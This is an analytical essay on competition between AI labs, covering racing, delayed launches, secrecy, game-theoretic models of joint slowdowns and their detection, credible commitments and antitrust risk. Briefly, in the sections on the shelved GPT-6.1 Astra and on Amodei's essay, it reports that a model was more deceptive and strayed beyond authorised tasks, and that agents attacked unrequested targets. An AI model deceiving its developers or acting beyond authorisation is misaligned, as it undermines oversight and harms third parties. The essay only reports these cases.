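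R1 had a more direct effect in China. In the spring of 2025, the Financial Times reported that local start-ups were changing their plans after DeepSeek's success. Baichuan narrowed its focus to medicine, and 01.AI, which had already stopped training the largest models, built its services on DeepSeek's. Moonshot instead cut its marketing budget to put more into training. Eighteen months later, it released Kimi K3.

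When Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, they gave these researchers far more computing power than the start-ups had. This reduced the number of competitors but may have increased the total effort. Large companies that fall behind can also spend money to catch up. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory.

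## Silence, delay and announced restraint

A lab that doesn't want to provoke its rivals can launch quietly, launch late, or keep its results to itself. It can also announce that it is slowing down and ask its rivals to do the same.

### Launching quietly or late

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changing the launch's timing, its publicity or the way the model was sold would affect racing between labs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the forecasters expected less racing if OpenAI waited another six months or promoted GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that quiet promotion has limited effect when people can easily try a new capability themselves. Google declared a code red within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, even though OpenAI had released it as a free "research preview".

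OpenAI didn't wait another six months, so nobody can check the forecast. It called its methods for predicting racing experimental.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. By Amodei's account, the delay lost Anthropic its lead in consumer AI. Waiting could hold back a race only until another lab launched something similar, which OpenAI did on November 30, 2022, so Anthropic's restraint delayed a race by at most about eight months.

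A lab's restraint delays a race less when more rivals are close to the frontier. Suppose Alder has a finished model that would start a race, and its rival Birch will launch a similar one on a random day in the next twelve months. If Alder waits six months, it postpones the race by 4.5 months on average. With three rivals like Birch, the same wait postpones it by 2.8 months on average.

A private assurance of restraint achieves even less. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic never made that a firm public commitment, so competitors had no promise to rely on, and Anthropic broke none by developing models that are now among the strongest available.

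### Publishing the speed and hiding the method

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details might speed up rival labs.

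The redactions limit spillovers, because rivals can't copy a method they can't see. But the published conclusion could make rivals speed up. A lab that doubted AI could accelerate research this much now has evidence that it can. Rivals may also have to revise their estimate of Anthropic's lead. If Birch is six months behind Alder and Alder is moving twice as fast, the gap in a year will be eighteen months at Birch's pace.

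Anthropic's earlier report, published in August, was less alarming. It described AI's speed-up of the company's research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

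"Less than two" was accurate if the estimate was 1.97, but it made Anthropic look slower than "about two" would have. A company that wanted to avoid alarming its rivals would choose that wording, but a cautious researcher with an uncertain estimate might too, so it doesn't show what Anthropic intended.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

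A lab with a disappointing model might prefer to say it is withholding the model for safety reasons. OpenAI's explanation is more believable than most because the company admitted a fault that could worry customers.

Rivals could learn little about OpenAI's speed from the cancelled launch. A lab can keep using an unreleased model in its own research, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A competitor that took the cancellation as a chance to slow down would have gained only a few weeks.

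### Whether ignorance makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) argues that labs take more risks when they know their position in the race. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team's skill is random, and each team chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the care the team took, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

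The table gives the model's results for two teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster. Care runs from 0 to 1, and skill from 0 to either 1 or 2, with every value equally likely.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, skill from 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster, skill from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

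Teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability have no reason to behave differently, so they take the same care. A team has to cut corners to have any chance if it learns it is weak, or to stay ahead if it learns its rival is close. If both teams know that one leads by 0.3, for example, the leader's level of care can't exceed 0.3, because its rival could then win by taking none.

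In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that labs should probably be open about their safety techniques and goals. But he thought openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer when advanced AI is near, which is when a leader most needs time for safety work.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that more information does not always raise the risk. It does so in the 2016 model because the team that is ahead always wins, however small its lead, which forces a narrow leader to cut corners. If a team that is behind can still win by luck, public knowledge of capabilities can make the race safer.

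Each team in the 2016 model also chooses its level of care only once, so no team can respond if it discovers that another is cutting corners. Real labs can respond, but secrecy makes that harder.

### How secrecy undermines a joint slowdown

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If either firm's models get ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. The firms avoid this risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research.

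Suppose Alder and Birch are pacing, and safety research moves at half their top speed. If Alder secretly starts to race and Birch finds out six months later, Alder will be three months of full-speed work ahead. Birch can punish Alder by racing too, but it can never close the gap. Alder will therefore cheat if the profits from a permanent lead outweigh the added risk of disaster.

The table shows the longest detection delay at which pacing can last. It assumes that a year of full-speed work raises a lab's profits by 82% and cuts its rival's by 33%, and that labs discount future profits at 30% a year.

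| Yearly chance of disaster while models are ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 9.5% | None, since labs race even if rivals see everything |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 14% | 15 months |
| 18% | Nearly 3 years |
| Above 26% | Any delay |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low, the gains from racing outweigh the risk even without secrecy. When it is high, a lab would rather keep pace than race, even if it could cheat unnoticed for years.

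Labs may never start pacing even when they could sustain it. Between the two extremes in the table, racing is also stable, because a lab that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Both labs might prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Faster safety research and more patience about profits both make pacing easier to sustain.

Letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the labs and report on unreleased models could shorten the delay. Rivals would need to know only how capable those models are, so a lab could keep its methods secret. But when a lab redacts the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion, as Anthropic did, rivals have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

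The model assumes that the two firms, Alder and Birch, agree on how dangerous their work is. If Alder instead puts the yearly chance of disaster at 14% and Birch puts it at 8%, Birch will race even if it can see everything Alder does. Transparency can't resolve that disagreement unless it changes Birch's estimate.

### When faster detection backfires

*Racing to Ruin* examines a harder decision, in which a firm that stops can't start again. The danger continues until both firms have stopped, and each learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. Each firm also thinks the other might never stop, whatever happens.

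A lab might stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster detection helps here, because the rival notices sooner and the lab spends less time falling behind while the danger continues. Alternatively, both labs might stop at an agreed time. Each lab is then tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. Faster detection makes this plan harder to carry out, because a shorter wait for confirmation does less harm and is therefore more tempting.

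The table shows how much trust each approach requires, where trust is the probability each lab gives to the other being willing to stop at all. It uses the parameters of the paper's example and treats the paper's unit of time as a year, so constant racing would bring disaster after one year on average.

| Average delay before a rival notices a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
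|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 4 months | 24% | 7% |

Suppose each lab's trust is 8%. With a three-year delay, the labs can stop together. With a one-year delay, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, so they race until a disaster happens. With a four-month delay, a lab gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise race until it noticed. Shortening the delay through better monitoring can therefore raise the risk of disaster before lowering it.

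The labs need so little trust only because disaster is so close. If disaster were 20 months away on average, a one-year delay would require 58% trust to stop together and 25% to stop first.

If neither firm doubts that the other would stop, monitoring helps more straightforwardly. When detection is very slow, the two firms may still race forever, because whichever stops first is exposed for too long. When detection is fast enough, both eventually stop. They go somewhat further than they would with perfect monitoring, because each would like the other to stop first, but the expected overshoot shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

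### Whether a promise to slow down is believable

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan had three steps:

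1. Labs give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other companies and governments.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Hassabis soon backed it too. It was unclear how far the companies would go, according to the Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026).

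A lab's support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence that it will slow down. In the simple contest for a prize of 100, two equal labs, Alder and Birch, each spend 25 and expect to make 25. If both cut their spending to 10, each still has an even chance of winning and expects to make 40. A lab can therefore favour a joint slowdown without believing in any danger. But if Birch cuts its spending to 10, Alder does best to spend about 22, which raises its expected profit to 47. So a lab that plans to break the agreement has just as much reason to endorse it as one that plans to keep it.

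A call for everyone to slow down is riskier for a leading lab, which could lose its lead, than for a lab that is behind, which would gain time to catch up. But the leader loses nothing until it actually slows down, and it can make its own slowdown conditional on everyone else's.

Opening a lab to evaluators is a better signal of restraint than an announcement alone, because it is riskier for a lab that intends to cheat. Suppose secretly racing is worth 8 to a lab, and it would lose 20 if outsiders found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 2, so the lab gains by cheating. If evaluators inside the lab raise that chance to 60%, the expected loss is 12, and the lab no longer gains by cheating. A lab that plans to keep its word gives up only some privacy.

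Anthropic's September commitment covered access for evaluators but set no limit on its speed, so evaluators had no such limit to check. Less than two months later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. This doesn't show bad faith, since Amodei had named that acceleration as a reason to slow down. But a rival watching Anthropic's actions would have had little reason to relax.

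Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, by proposing a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can take over its own development, and pace the frontier. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

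Amodei's essay also describes how restraint can spread without an agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, announcing a safety practice leads rivals to spend more on safety. The evidence is his own account, and he has an interest in people believing it. Labs may also copy practices that appeal to recruits more readily than they would give up a lead.

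On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House that included internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. According to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules. A lab that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### What a slowdown would have to measure

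Labs that agreed to slow down would need a way to measure their speed. Training compute is one candidate because outsiders can partly estimate it from chip purchases and electricity use. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave reasons to doubt this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of recent gains in capability. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

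Suppose better algorithms make each chip three times as useful every year. A lab that kept its training compute fixed for two years could still train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. A limit on compute alone would therefore allow a lot of progress.

A limit on capabilities has a different weakness. Labs now have reason to report the highest test scores they can, but under such a limit they would want their unreleased models to score low. Evaluators would have to make sure that labs weren't hiding what their models could do.

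Kaplan's post may also encourage rivals to speed up, whatever its purpose. Labs with few chips learned from it that Anthropic had built leading models with less training compute than outsiders believed. Kaplan added that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, which gives rivals a reason to keep buying chips.

### What a government could promise

A government faces a similar problem when other countries fear what it might do with powerful AI. Patell and Guest consider countries that might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power. Such a country would have to believe that AI could provide this power, that the United States was likely to gain it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the country's survival.

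Suppose the country gives each of these beliefs a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The overall danger is then 12.5%. If the country would attack only when the danger was above 10%, the United States could prevent the attack by lowering the last probability below 40%. A promise of restraint can therefore prevent an attack without being fully convincing.

Costly signals become weaker as the gain from breaking a promise grows. If a government would gain 5 by breaking a promise and lose 10 in penalties, it has reason to keep its word. If AI later raises the gain to 500, the same penalty is too small to deter it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited.

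They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out the threat later. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how AI models behave, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. They regard others, such as shields and escrow arrangements, as more speculative.

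Labs' promises have the same weakness, because the revenue a lab forgoes today may be tiny compared with what it hopes to win. A lab could limit its own options by giving up the computers it would need to race. SpaceX has done something like this by renting computing capacity to Anthropic, although SpaceX will soon be free to end the contract.

Foreign governments may also treat a company's announcements as evidence about its country. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's capabilities to American state power. A lab that announces a breakthrough to impress investors could therefore alarm a foreign government. If the lab promised restraint, that government might not be reassured unless Washington made a similar promise.

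### When restraint looks like collusion

Competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law, because customers then pay more or get less. A joint slowdown would limit how quickly labs improve their products, and the contest example shows that it could raise their profits even if AI posed no danger. Regulators and courts therefore have reason to suspect the labs' motives.

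US law doesn't normally punish companies just for behaving alike, but public statements can be evidence of an agreement or an invitation to make one. In 2004, the chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a call how the company would end a price war if its only major competitor cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, even though it didn't allege that the competitor had accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. The government also investigated US airlines, and passengers sued them, after executives publicly praised "discipline" in adding seats. The government brought no charges, but American and Southwest paid a total of $60 million to settle with passengers.

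Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026). *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) dates the filing of the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, to September 18. The executives' public support for Amodei isn't proof of an agreement, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show that customers have already been harmed. But even a weak lawsuit can make executives more careful about what they say.

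The statements most useful for coordinating a slowdown also tend to carry the most legal risk. The table gives a rough ranking, but the actual risk would depend on the wording and circumstances.

| Statement | What a rival learns | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| "We delayed this model because it failed our tests" | Why one model is late | Low |
| "Evaluators may inspect our work" | That cheating on later promises would be harder | Low |
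| "We will slow down if our competitors do" | How to get the lab to slow down | Higher, since it resembles an invitation |
| "We and our competitors have agreed on a speed limit" | Exactly what each lab has promised | Highest, unless the government permits it |

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging". The phrase implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can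 distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether such cooperation needs special protection.

An exemption limited to verified safety measures would be easier to defend than a general permission to slow down. Labs could share test results and agree on safeguards without agreeing on how much to spend or when to launch. But the narrower exemption would leave out the speed limit, the part of Amodei's plan that most directly addresses the race.

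A law that limited every lab's speed would make a private agreement unnecessary. US courts generally protect companies from antitrust liability when they jointly ask the government for legislation, even if the legislation would reduce competition. A lab can therefore tell Congress what limits it would accept with less legal risk than proposing them to its rivals, who can still read the testimony.
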